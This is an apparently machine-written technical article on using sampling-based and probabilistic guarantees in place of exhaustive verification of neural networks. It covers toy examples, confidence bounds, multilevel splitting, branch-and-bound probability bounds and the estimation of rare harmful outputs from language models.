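# Statistical and probabilistic guarantees as substitutes for exhaustive verification of neural networks in high dimensions

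## Proof over every input and evidence from a sample

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to establish, before anyone relies on a trained network, that its outputs have some stated property. A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, often millions of them, and nobody can work out the network's behaviour by reading them the way a programmer reads code. Running the network on test examples shows only what it does on those examples, whereas verification aims to prove that the property holds for every input in a region.

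The computation such proofs require grows very quickly with the size of the network and its inputs, so researchers have also developed guarantees that rest on random sampling. One family estimates how often a network fails when its inputs follow a stated distribution. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the network's most common answer. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to give each new input a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. How far each method can replace a proof depends on details that are easy to confuse, starting with what is random.

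### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Take a classifier that reads two sensor values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and returns "normal" or "alarm". It has two hidden units. Each applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = h_1 + h_2.$$

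The classifier returns "alarm" when the score $s$ exceeds 0.999, and "normal" otherwise.

The *input domain* is the set of all inputs over which one makes a claim, here the unit square. Suppose the engineer knows that every reading in the square is harmless. The *property* is a condition that each input either satisfies or violates, here that the output is "normal". The inputs that violate it form the *failure set*. One can show algebraically that the score reaches 1 along the whole edge $x_1 = 1$, and that the failure set is a strip about 0.0005 wide beside it.

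That strip matters more when readings land in it more often. An *input distribution* describes how often to expect each input, and the *failure probability* is the probability that an input drawn from it falls in the failure set. If readings are spread evenly over the square, the failure probability is about 0.0005, or one reading in 2,000. If the first sensor tends to stick at its maximum, the same network fails most of the time.

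So this classifier does not meet a *worst-case guarantee*, which requires the failure set to be empty, but it does meet a *distributional guarantee* that the failure probability under evenly spread readings is below 0.001. As Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, worst-case verification determines only whether any input fails, not what share of inputs fail.

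### What verifiers do and how far they get

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the worst-case problem in its usual form, which is to show that $\Phi(x) \notin \mathcal{S}$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$, where $\Phi$ is a network, $\mathcal{X}$ is a set of inputs and $\mathcal{S}$ is a set of unsafe outputs. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. ReLU networks allow a complete method because each unit is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once the phase of every unit is fixed, the network is linear, so a linear program can quickly find its largest output. The toy classifier has four combinations of phases. The largest score over all four is 1, which yields a counterexample such as $(1, 0.5)$. If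 the alarm threshold were 1.5, the same four maxima would prove the property. A faster, incomplete method skips the case split and uses only the fact that $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $s$ is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property for a threshold of 1.5. Practical verifiers combine the two methods, starting from loose bounds and splitting a unit into its phases only where the bounds are inconclusive. The solver in *Reluplex* (2017) also delays splitting. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how it repairs one violated ReLU at a time and creates two new subproblems when it has to split.

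Each extra unit doubles the number of phase combinations, and the 300-unit aircraft networks on which *Reluplex* ran its tests have $2^{300}$ of them, about $10^{90}$. A general shortcut probably does not exist, because *Reluplex* proved the problem NP-complete, meaning that its solutions are quick to check but nobody knows a method that is fast on every case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) tightened the argument by showing that once the phase of every ReLU is guessed, what remains is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. A benchmark that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* illustrates why the problem is hard. Its proposer takes a logical formula in 3-SAT form, with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses, and builds a ReLU network with one hidden layer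 of $c + 2v$ units. Some input to the network produces a forbidden output exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such formula.

Verification tools can do well on particular networks even though the problem is hard in the worst case. At the 2026 competition the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, mostly under time limits of seconds or minutes.

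| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGGNet16, yet the tool fails on them far more often, partly because they use functions that are harder to handle than ReLU. The choice of problems also affects difficulty. The proposers of the transformer benchmark removed the images that a simple method could verify, while some of the VGGNet16 problems perturb a single pixel. Another tool, ACT, claimed to have solved all 200 transformer problems.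 That claim needs more support than ACT's score, because the proposers had also removed the images with known counterexamples, which makes the benchmark unlikely to reveal a false claim of proof, and because ACT was penalized for wrong answers elsewhere.

All but a few of these problems concern a bounded, often tiny, region. Each transformer problem, for example, lets every pixel of one image change by up to 1/255 of its range. Results for language models are much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, but they cover only the attention computation in single early layers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why brute force cannot verify the whole model. The number of token sequences grows exponentially with length, and in the worst case a sound verifier that can only query the model needs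 a number of queries proportional to the number of sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of length ten.

Worst-case claims also have weaknesses. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network runs in finite precision, and Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict for inputs very close to a boundary can depend on the details of the computation. Verifiers have bugs too, and a "proved" verdict comes without an error rate for the tool that issued it. In the main track, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN.

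### Two numbers in place of one

A guarantee from a sample takes the form "with confidence $1-\delta$, the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$". Here $\varepsilon$ limits how often the network fails under the input distribution. A random sample can miss a large failure set by chance, and $\delta$ limits the probability of that error. The *confidence level* $1-\delta$ is the minimum probability, over the random draw of the sample, that the procedure yields a true bound.

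Suppose a system handles a million inputs a day under a bound with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$. If the bound is true, the operator should expect at most about 1,000 failures a day. The 5% is the chance, taken once when the test was run, of getting a false bound. A false bound stays false for as long as the system is in service, so the 5% does not mean extra failures on some days. Authors use the letters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ differently, which makes the two quantities easier to confuse. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of statistical methods for autonomous systems, uses $\delta$ for the share of behaviours that may fail, which is $\varepsilon$ here.

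### The bound after a clean run

Draw $n$ inputs independently from the input distribution and run the network on each. Let $p$ be the true failure probability, which nobody knows. One test passes with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose they all do. Choose $U$ so that $(1-U)^n = \delta$, that is,

$$U = 1 - \delta^{1/n},$$

and claim that $p \le U$. The claim is false only if $p > U$, and in that case the probability of a clean run was $(1-p)^n < (1-U)^n = \delta$. So whatever $p$ is, the procedure produces a false claim with probability below $\delta$. For large $n$ the bound is close to $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, and since $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3, it comes to about $3/n$ at 95% confidence.

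To claim $\varepsilon = 0.001$ at that confidence takes 2,995 clean tests. A network that fails 0.11% of the time would pass them all with probability 3.7%, and the resulting bound would be slightly false. A network that fails 1% of the time would pass with probability below one in ten trillion. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ the same formula gives about 3 billion clean tests, or 35 days at a thousand tests a second. Raising the confidence adds far fewer tests than tightening the bound. Cutting $\delta$ from one in twenty to one in a million raises 2,995 tests to 13,809, but cutting $\varepsilon$ by a factor of a million multiplies the tests by about a million. Methods such as multilevel splitting, which estimates a very small probability as a product of larger conditional ones, are designed to avoid that increase.

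The derivation requires the engineer to fix the network and the number of tests before drawing the sample, and to draw the tests at random. Both conditions are easy to break in practice. If a test fails and the engineer retrains the network on that failure, a clean second run on the same inputs supports no bound, because the training has already used the tests. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, spreads its test points evenly by a fixed sequence instead of drawing them at random. It then searches around the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", and the organisers penalised two of its 21 answers on a benchmark of image generators. Such a verdict has no $\delta$, because nobody can calculate the procedure's probability of missing a failure set.

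### When some tests fail

If $x$ of the $n$ tests fail, the fraction $x/n$ is the *Monte Carlo estimate* of the failure probability. The standard way to put limits around it is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give it as the pair $L$, $U$ that solves

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}L^{k}(1-L)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}U^{k}(1-U)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2},$$

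where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. The upper end $U$ is the failure probability at which seeing $x$ failures or fewer would have probability only $\alpha/2$, and the lower end $L$ is the one at which seeing $x$ or more would be equally unlikely. Three failures in 10,000 tests give an estimate of 0.0003 and a 95% interval from about 0.00006 to 0.00088. The toy classifier, with its true value of 0.0005, could easily produce that result.

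With no failures, $L$ is zero and $U$ is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$, about $3.7/n$ at 95% confidence. This is larger than the earlier $3/n$ because the two-sided interval reserves half of its error allowance for the lower end. Anyone who needs only an upper limit can use the whole allowance there. With that one-sided limit, the claim that $p \le 0.001$ can still hold after a single failure, but the number of tests needed rises from 2,995 to about 4,740.

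Nazeri and colleagues apply the interval to a language model's answers to one fixed prompt, and use a separate classifier to label each answer harmful or harmless. Only the model's choice of words is random, so the result bounds the risk for that prompt alone. At a low temperature, the setting that controls how varied the wording is, they saw no harmful answers, and the lower end of the interval was zero. At a higher temperature they saw four. They object that the lower limit of zero, though true, does not show whether the model can produce harm at all.

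### Why the number of inputs drops out

Neither formula contains the dimension of the input. Each test reduces an input to one bit, pass or fail, and the number of failures in $n$ independent tests follows a binomial distribution that depends only on $n$ and $p$. The 2,995 tests without a failure therefore support the same claim for an aircraft network with five inputs and for an image network with 150,000. A larger network makes each test slower but doesn't require more tests. A grid with ten points along each axis would need $10^5$ points for the aircraft network and $10^{150{,}000}$ for the image network, and would still prove nothing about the inputs between its points. Sampling needs fewer tests because it only measures the probability of failure and gives no information about where the failures lie.

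A distributional guarantee can be proved without sampling, but the input dimension then matters again. Fazlyab and colleagues take an ellipsoid that contains the random input with probability at least $q$ and try to prove that the network is safe on all of it. If they succeed, the network is safe with probability at least $q$, with no $\delta$. When they know only the mean and covariance of the input, the ellipsoid has to extend $\sqrt{n/(1-q)}$ standard deviations from the mean, where $n$ is now the input dimension. For $q = 0.999$, that is about 45 standard deviations with two input dimensions and about 1,750 with the 3,072 values of a small colour image. If the input is known to be Gaussian, the figure for the image falls to about 58, but the region is still very large and consists almost entirely of inputs that would almost never occur.

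### Where the randomness comes from

The randomness in a sampled guarantee comes from noise that the verifier adds, a model of the environment, or examples collected from the world. The source determines which assumptions about the world the confidence level depends on.

In randomized smoothing, whoever makes the guarantee adds noise to one fixed input at a time. They choose the noise distribution and know it exactly, so the sampling step needs no assumption about which inputs will appear in deployment. The sample counts are used to calculate a certified radius, a distance around the input within which the classifier's answer cannot change.

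Failure-probability estimates usually draw their inputs from a model of the environment, such as a simulator or a formula for sensor noise. Fazlyab and colleagues list data rounding, preprocessing and background noise as typical sources of random input error. The resulting bound holds for the environment model, and a separate argument is needed to show that the model resembles the world. Proofs can also depend on such a model. One competition benchmark joins a network to an image generator that produces road scenes from five numbers, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 problems. A proof on this benchmark covers only the scenes that the generator can produce.

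Conformal prediction uses a *calibration set* of examples collected from the world, and their distribution doesn't have to be specified. The future input must come from the same source as the calibration examples, or at least be exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of old and new examples is equally likely. A camera system calibrated on one city's streets and then used in another can break that condition, and the calibration examples alone would not reveal this.

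## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

About 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim that a network fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. An engineer may need to establish a much lower failure rate, or may want to estimate the failure probability itself rather than an upper bound on it. With plain sampling, both goals require many more runs of the network, and most of the methods below are designed to give the same answer with fewer.

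Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define the target with three ingredients: a network, an input distribution with density $f(x)$, and a score function $s(x)$. The score function turns the network's output into one number, which is zero or more exactly when the input violates the property. The failure probability is then the integral

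$$p = \int \mathbf{1}[s(x) \ge 0]\, f(x)\, dx,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For an image classifier, a natural score is the largest output among the wrong classes minus the output for the right one. For the toy classifier with two sensors, it is the alarm score minus 0.999. With evenly spread readings, $f$ equals 1 everywhere on the unit square, and the integral is just the area of the failing strip, about 0.0005. Nobody can work out the corresponding volume by hand for a network with 3,072 inputs.

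### What plain sampling costs

A single random test returns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Averaging $N$ independent tests divides that by $\sqrt{N}$. As a fraction of $p$, the typical error of the Monte Carlo estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

Setting this relative error to 10% gives $N \approx 100/p$, so the sample has to contain about 100 failures, whatever the value of $p$. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) derives a stricter requirement from Markov's inequality, which holds at every sample size. For less than a 5% chance of a relative error above 10%, this bound requires about $2{,}000/p$ tests.

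Estimating a failure probability of $p = 10^{-6}$ with a 10% relative error takes 100 million forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the network on one input). At $p = 10^{-10}$ it takes a trillion. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for 5 million passes through an image classifier with roughly 2 million parameters. At that speed, a trillion passes would take 23 years.

### Drawing from a different distribution

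Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution under which failures are common, then corrects for the change. If the new density is $g$, each failing input counts as $f(x)/g(x)$ instead of 1, which keeps the average equal to $p$. Suppose the network has one input, which follows a standard normal distribution, and fails when that input exceeds 4.75. This happens about once in a million draws. If the sampler draws from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, half of the draws fail, and about 540 draws give a relative error of 10%.

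The estimate can miss a failure region that the new distribution rarely reaches. Suppose the same network also fails below −4.75, so that the true failure probability doubles. A sampler centred on 4.75 reaches the second region about once in $10^{21}$ draws, so the estimate will be half the true value, with a small error bar. If a draw did land there, its weight would be around $5 \times 10^{14}$ and would make the average far too large. Bai and colleagues describe this problem and design a search to avoid it. They find the most probable failing input by solving an optimisation problem in which integer variables encode whether each ReLU unit is active. They then exclude the half-space that this point covers and repeat the search until no failing input remains. Finally, they sample from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point found.

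The search works for Gaussian inputs and for models built from linear pieces. The sample count leaves out the work of the last search, which has to show that no failing inputs remain outside the regions already cut away. That is a worst-case verification problem. Webb and colleagues have another objection to importance sampling, which is that it scales poorly with the number of inputs. The weight is a product over independent inputs, so small mismatches compound. If a slightly wrong $g$ raises the mean squared weight by 1% per input, 3,072 inputs raise it by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{13}$.

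### Reaching the failure set in steps

Multilevel splitting keeps the original distribution and breaks the rare event into a chain of common ones. Kahn and Harris introduced the idea in 1951 to estimate particle transmission, and engineers use a close relative under the name subset simulation. It sets a rising series of score levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$ and writes

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(X) \ge L_k \mid s(X) \ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

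Each factor is the probability that an input that has reached one level also reaches the next. If every factor is about 0.1, a modest sample is enough to estimate each one well, and the product of six is about one in a million.

The adaptive version that Webb and colleagues use chooses the levels as it goes. With a population of $N$ inputs, it runs as follows.

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
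2. Set the next level at the score that only the top tenth of the population reaches, or at zero if that score is already above zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of the population that reaches the level.
4. Discard the rest, and refill the population to $N$ by copying survivors at random.
5. Move every copy $M$ times by a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. Then return to step 2 with the new scores, unless the level was zero.

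The moves in step 5 separate the copies from one another. For each move, the program proposes a random point near the copy's current one and runs the network on it. If the input distribution is uniform, the program accepts the point if it lies inside the input domain and its score is at least the current level, and otherwise leaves the copy where it is. For other distributions, the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule also compares the input densities at the current and proposed points. Webb and colleagues tune the size of the moves so that the program accepts about 23% of proposals.

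In the toy classifier, the share of the unit square with an alarm score of at least $t$ is $(1-t)(3-t)/4$, so the levels are easy to check. Of 10,000 random readings, the top thousand score about 0.817 or more, which sets the first level. After copying and moving, the top thousand of the new population score about 0.980 or more, and in the next round about 0.998 or more. The next level would exceed the alarm threshold of 0.999, so the program uses the threshold instead, and about half of the last population lies above it. The product $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5$ is 0.0005, which matches the formula at $t = 0.999$.

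If the network never fails, the levels keep rising without reaching zero and this loop never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore set a smallest probability of interest, $P_{\min}$, and return an estimate of zero once the running product drops below it.

### When splitting starts to pay

Every proposed move requires a forward pass, whether or not the chain accepts it. On a small network, Webb and colleagues used $N = 10{,}000$ inputs, $M = 1{,}000$ moves and a survival rate of one tenth.

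For $p = 10^{-6}$ there are six factors, with five rounds of moves between them. The first population takes 10,000 passes and each round takes $10{,}000 \times 1{,}000$, or 10 million, for a total of 50,010,000 passes. For $p = 10^{-10}$ there are ten factors and nine rounds, for a total of 90,010,000. The published algorithm runs one more round after reaching the failure set. This round takes another 10 million passes and produces fresh examples of failing inputs, but it isn't necessary for the estimate.

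A fair comparison with plain sampling requires both methods to have the same error. A factor of 0.1 estimated from $N$ independent points has a squared relative error of $0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N$, and the squared errors of the factors add. With $N = 10{,}000$, six factors therefore give a relative error of $\sqrt{54/10{,}000}$, about 7%. This is the best case, in which the moves have made the copies effectively independent.

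| Failure probability | Passes with splitting | Relative error, best case | Passes with plain sampling for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (toy classifier) | 30 million | 5% | 0.7 million |
| $10^{-6}$ | 50 million | 7% | 185 million |
| $10^{-10}$ | 90 million | 9% | 1.1 trillion |

On the toy classifier, splitting takes about forty times as much computation as drawing random readings. Splitting is more efficient for rarer failures, by a factor of less than four at a failure probability of one in a million and about 12,000 at $10^{-10}$. With these settings, the two methods need the same amount of computation when the failure probability is about five in a million. Cutting the number of moves from 1,000 to 100 raises that probability to about one in ten thousand, if 100 moves are enough to separate the copies.

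Leaving out the chains makes splitting look more efficient than it is. Only 60,000 scores enter the estimate at $p = 10^{-6}$, and counting those alone would suggest that splitting needs 3,000 times fewer calls to the model than plain sampling. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024), a review of methods for industrial safety studies, describes the same problem in general terms. The lowest variance one can expect from splitting is proportional to $p^2\log(1/p)$, far below the $p(1-p)$ of plain sampling, but the chains can greatly increase the number of calls to the model.

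### The tests by Webb and colleagues

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting where they could check the answers. They used a small published network that takes six numbers about two cars and predicts whether the cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled all 500 properties to be tested, of which 172 can fail. For each property, the researchers used a uniform distribution over the allowed inputs, ran splitting, and also drew $10^{10}$ plain samples.

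Both methods returned zero for all 328 properties that cannot fail. Plain sampling also returned zero for 8 of the 172 that can, while splitting found failing inputs for all 8. By the $3/n$ rule, $10^{10}$ samples without a failure put the failure probability below about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ at 95% confidence, so these eight failures are probably rarer than that. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds and a plain run about 3 minutes. This difference means little for common failures, because plain sampling would have needed only a small part of its $10^{10}$ draws to find them.

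A positive estimate from splitting comes with at least one failing input, which anyone can check by running the network on it. That input disproves the worst-case guarantee, but an estimate of zero does not settle whether the guarantee holds.

The researchers then trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels) and on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 3,072 values). For ten test images from each set, they estimated how often randomly changing every pixel, by up to a fixed amount, changes the predicted class. Where plain sampling with 5 billion draws still found failures, its estimates agreed closely with those from splitting. Splitting took a few minutes per estimate, compared with about twenty for plain sampling. On MNIST, 250 moves per chain gave acceptable accuracy, but CIFAR-10 needed more moves to match it.

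The largest network tested was a DenseNet image classifier with about 2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain estimates from 5 million samples. Each population had only 300 inputs, the most that fitted in memory at once. At that size, the best-case relative error of a single run is 30% at $p = 10^{-3}$ and 42% at $10^{-6}$. The plots average 30 runs and span many orders of magnitude, so error bars of that size are barely visible. An error of 42% matters little for telling a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure, but it matters more for showing that a network meets a numerical limit.

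In a last experiment, a digit classifier was trained for 100 rounds to be robust to pixel changes of up to 0.1 of the full range. The estimated failure probability for changes of up to 0.2 fell during this training, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 rounds. The training method can also produce certificates, which are proofs that no change up to a given size alters the class. Computing them exhausted the graphics card's memory at 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 in the first 31 rounds, while splitting still produced an estimate. The share of images with certificates is a lower limit on the share that are robust, and the share for which splitting returns zero is an upper limit, since a robust image can never produce a failing input.

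### What the estimate lacks

For plain sampling, the Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees its confidence level at any sample size. Splitting has no such guarantee, because after the first level the inputs are not independent and the number of survivors doesn't follow a binomial distribution. In theory, the splitting estimate is right on average if the chains sample each level perfectly and the scores have a continuous distribution. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that real chains, which run for a limited number of moves from copied starting points, don't sample perfectly. Bousquet argues that convergence in the limit is weak evidence for a certification authority, since it is hard to tell when a calculation has reached that limit. He is writing about estimators that replace an expensive simulator with a cheap approximation, but the argument applies here too. He asks for an inequality that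 limits the probability of a given error at the sample size actually used.

The program returns zero when its running estimate falls below $P_{\min}$, but the true failure probability could still be above $P_{\min}$ if the estimate is inaccurate.

The evidence that splitting is accurate is also weakest for the rarest failures, where splitting is most useful. To study how the settings affect bias on the collision network, Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling on properties that fail more often than about 3 times in 10 million, because plain sampling is unreliable below that rate. They had no independent failure rates for the eight rarest properties. The verifiers had confirmed that those properties can fail but had not measured how often.

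The method depends heavily on the score function, because the levels only lead to the failure set if inputs close to failure score higher than others. If the score only records pass or fail, every input in the first population has the same score, so they all reach the level and the factor is 1. The program then repeats the same round until a chain happens to find a failure. The stopping rule does not help, because the running estimate never drops.

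A more realistic problem is a score that leads to one failure region and away from another. Suppose a network fails with probability $10^{-13}$ in a region that the score climbs towards smoothly, and with probability $10^{-10}$ in a small isolated pocket surrounded by low-scoring inputs. The first rounds try about 10 million points, so the chance that any of them lands in the pocket is roughly one in a thousand. Later rounds move towards higher scores and away from the pocket. The splitting estimate is then about $10^{-13}$, which is a thousand times too low. Thirty repeated runs would most likely all agree, since repetition measures the scatter of an estimate and cannot reveal an error that every run shares. Plain sampling with a trillion draws would have found the pocket about a hundred times.

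Slow chains cause a related error. After step 4, a population of 10,000 consists of copies of at most 1,000 different inputs. If the chains barely move these copies, the next factor is estimated from far fewer than 10,000 independent points, and errors build up from level to level. On the six-input collision network, Webb and colleagues found that the number of moves mattered little when only a tenth of the population survived each round, but a great deal at higher survival rates. CIFAR-10 images also needed longer chains than MNIST images, which have about a quarter as many inputs. So the number of moves needed depends on the input dimension, which does not appear in the formulas for plain sampling.

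### Proving bounds on the probability

Other methods prove lower and upper bounds on the failure probability, so they need no confidence level. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) starts from one box that covers the whole input domain. It computes limits on the network's output over the box with the fast, incomplete methods of worst-case verification. If the limits show that every input in the box fails, the program adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If they show that every input is safe, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and repeats the process, taking the undecided boxes with the most probability first.

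Suppose the toy classifier's unit square is cut into four equal squares. In both left squares, the upper bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$ sum to at most 0.5, well below the alarm threshold. This rules out failures in the left half, so the failure probability is at most 0.5. Further cuts narrow the undecided region toward the strip at the right edge. At every stage, the true failure probability lies between the lower and upper bounds, whatever the order of the cuts.

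Boetius and colleagues ran the method on the 300-unit ACAS Xu aircraft networks, using a desktop computer without a graphics card. The exact rates below come from another tool, ProVe_SLR, and show how long it takes to remove the remaining uncertainty.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact failure rate | Time for the exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N_{4,3}$ | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
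| $N_{4,9}$ | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| $N_{5,8}$ | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

For comparison, 10,000 random inputs to the first network would contain about 143 failures and give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2% to 1.7%. That is about as narrow as the proven interval after an hour, and a network of 300 units handles 10,000 inputs almost instantly. The proven interval, however, does not have the sampled interval's 5% chance of missing the true failure probability. The method is also far from certifying very low failure probabilities on these networks, because after an hour the undecided boxes still held between 0.2% and 0.6% of the probability, and the upper bound cannot fall below that share.

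The number of inputs limits the method more than the size of the network does. Boetius and colleagues tested their program on networks that use US census data to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. The program had to decide whether each network treats men and women alike. For a network with ten hidden units, it finished in under 30 minutes with up to seven input variables, but ran out of its one-hour limit with eight. With four variables, widening the network to 10,000 units hardly changed the time, although the larger networks were no more accurate on this task and may not have had more complicated boundaries. The general problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which computer scientists believe to be harder than finding a single one. Boetius and colleagues also say that a practical tool has to allow for rounding errors in the probabilities,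 which theirs doesn't yet do.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to decide how to cut the input space into boxes. The method keeps mostly the samples whose outputs lie near the border between safe and unsafe, and fits a regression tree to them, a model that divides the space through a series of yes-or-no questions. A verifier then checks each box, so a badly placed sample can slow the program but cannot make a bound false. The program stops when the undecided boxes together hold less than a chosen probability. Li, Chen and colleagues tested it on the ACAS Xu networks and a rocket-landing controller, and report speedups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound. Their inputs are Gaussian and therefore unbounded, so the program begins with a large bounded region. If that region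 holds 99.999% of the probability, as in their example, the proven upper bound on the failure probability cannot drop below one in 100,000, however long the program runs.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on whether hidden ReLU units are active or inactive, as the strongest worst-case verifiers do, instead of splitting on the inputs. Within each branch, two linear functions bound the output from above and below. Each gives a list of linear inequalities, and the probabilities that a random input satisfies the two lists are lower and upper bounds on the branch's share of the total probability. This method handles much larger networks than input splitting does. Wang and Tsiotras tested whether networks classifying images with added Gaussian noise keep their answer with probability at least 0.95, and allowed 120 seconds per question. On MNIST networks with ten layers of 1,024 units,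 the better of the two versions of BaB-prob settled 57% of the questions, against 7% for the method of Boetius and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 networks of the same size, it settled 100% against 43%. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, input splitting settled 92% of the questions, against 48% for BaB-prob.

These results are not strict proofs, though. Calculating the probability that a Gaussian input with thousands of dimensions satisfies a list of inequalities is slow, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling and report a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all their answers. The method is exact in principle, and better numerical integration could turn the results into proofs. For now they hold only with a stated confidence, and plain sampling of the network is hard to beat for that kind of guarantee. If a network's true failure probability is well below 5%, 180 runs without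 a failure are enough to show that it is under 5% with the same 99.99% confidence.

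## Rare failures in language models

The networks in the last section take a fixed list of numbers and always return the same output for it, whereas a language model takes text and usually draws its answer at random. The model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats.

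The methods described so far are harder to apply to language models. Splitting relies on small random changes to the input, but changing a single token can change a prompt's whole meaning, and no prompt lies halfway between two others. The input distribution is also harder to justify. Engineers can often describe sensor noise with a formula, but someone has to decide what a typical prompt looks like, and that decision can change the failure probability by orders of magnitude. Finally, a formula can rarely determine whether an answer is harmful, so a second program, often another neural network, has to label the answers, and its mistakes affect the estimate.

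### Bad prompts and unlucky answers

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the elicitation probability $e(x)$ of a prompt $x$ as the probability that one randomly drawn answer to it is harmful. The failure probability for a random query is the average of $e(x)$ over the prompt distribution.

Two models can have the same average failure rate but fail in different ways. Suppose the first model always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 and never to any other, while the second gives a harmful answer to every prompt with probability 1 in 10,000. Both fail on 0.01% of queries, and a test that sends each random prompt once cannot tell them apart. Someone who sends one randomly chosen prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer from the second model, but only a 0.01% chance from the first. But anyone who finds a bad prompt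 for the first model can share it, and it will produce a harmful answer every time.

So a claim about a language model's failure probability has to specify whether the prompt, the answer or both are random.

### The probability of a single token

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks its most probable token and its answer is not random. They define failure very simply, as the next token being one particular target. The prompts come from eight artificial distributions that choose each token independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, and another produces sequences of English words chosen according to how common they are.

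The models are tiny, with one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run each on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) prompts per distribution to measure the true probabilities. In each setting, they chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and gave each estimator about 65,000 model calls. With that budget, plain sampling would produce a one-in-a-million token in about one run out of sixteen.

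Two of the estimators use importance sampling. The first finds which tokens tend to raise the target's score at each position in the prompt, and draws those tokens more often. If this makes a prompt 1,000 times more likely to be drawn, a hit on that prompt is given a weight of 1/1,000. Because the method treats each position separately, it can miss combinations, such as when a model favours the target only if the last two tokens match. The second estimator draws whole prompts with a high target score more often, using a Markov chain that changes one token at a time.

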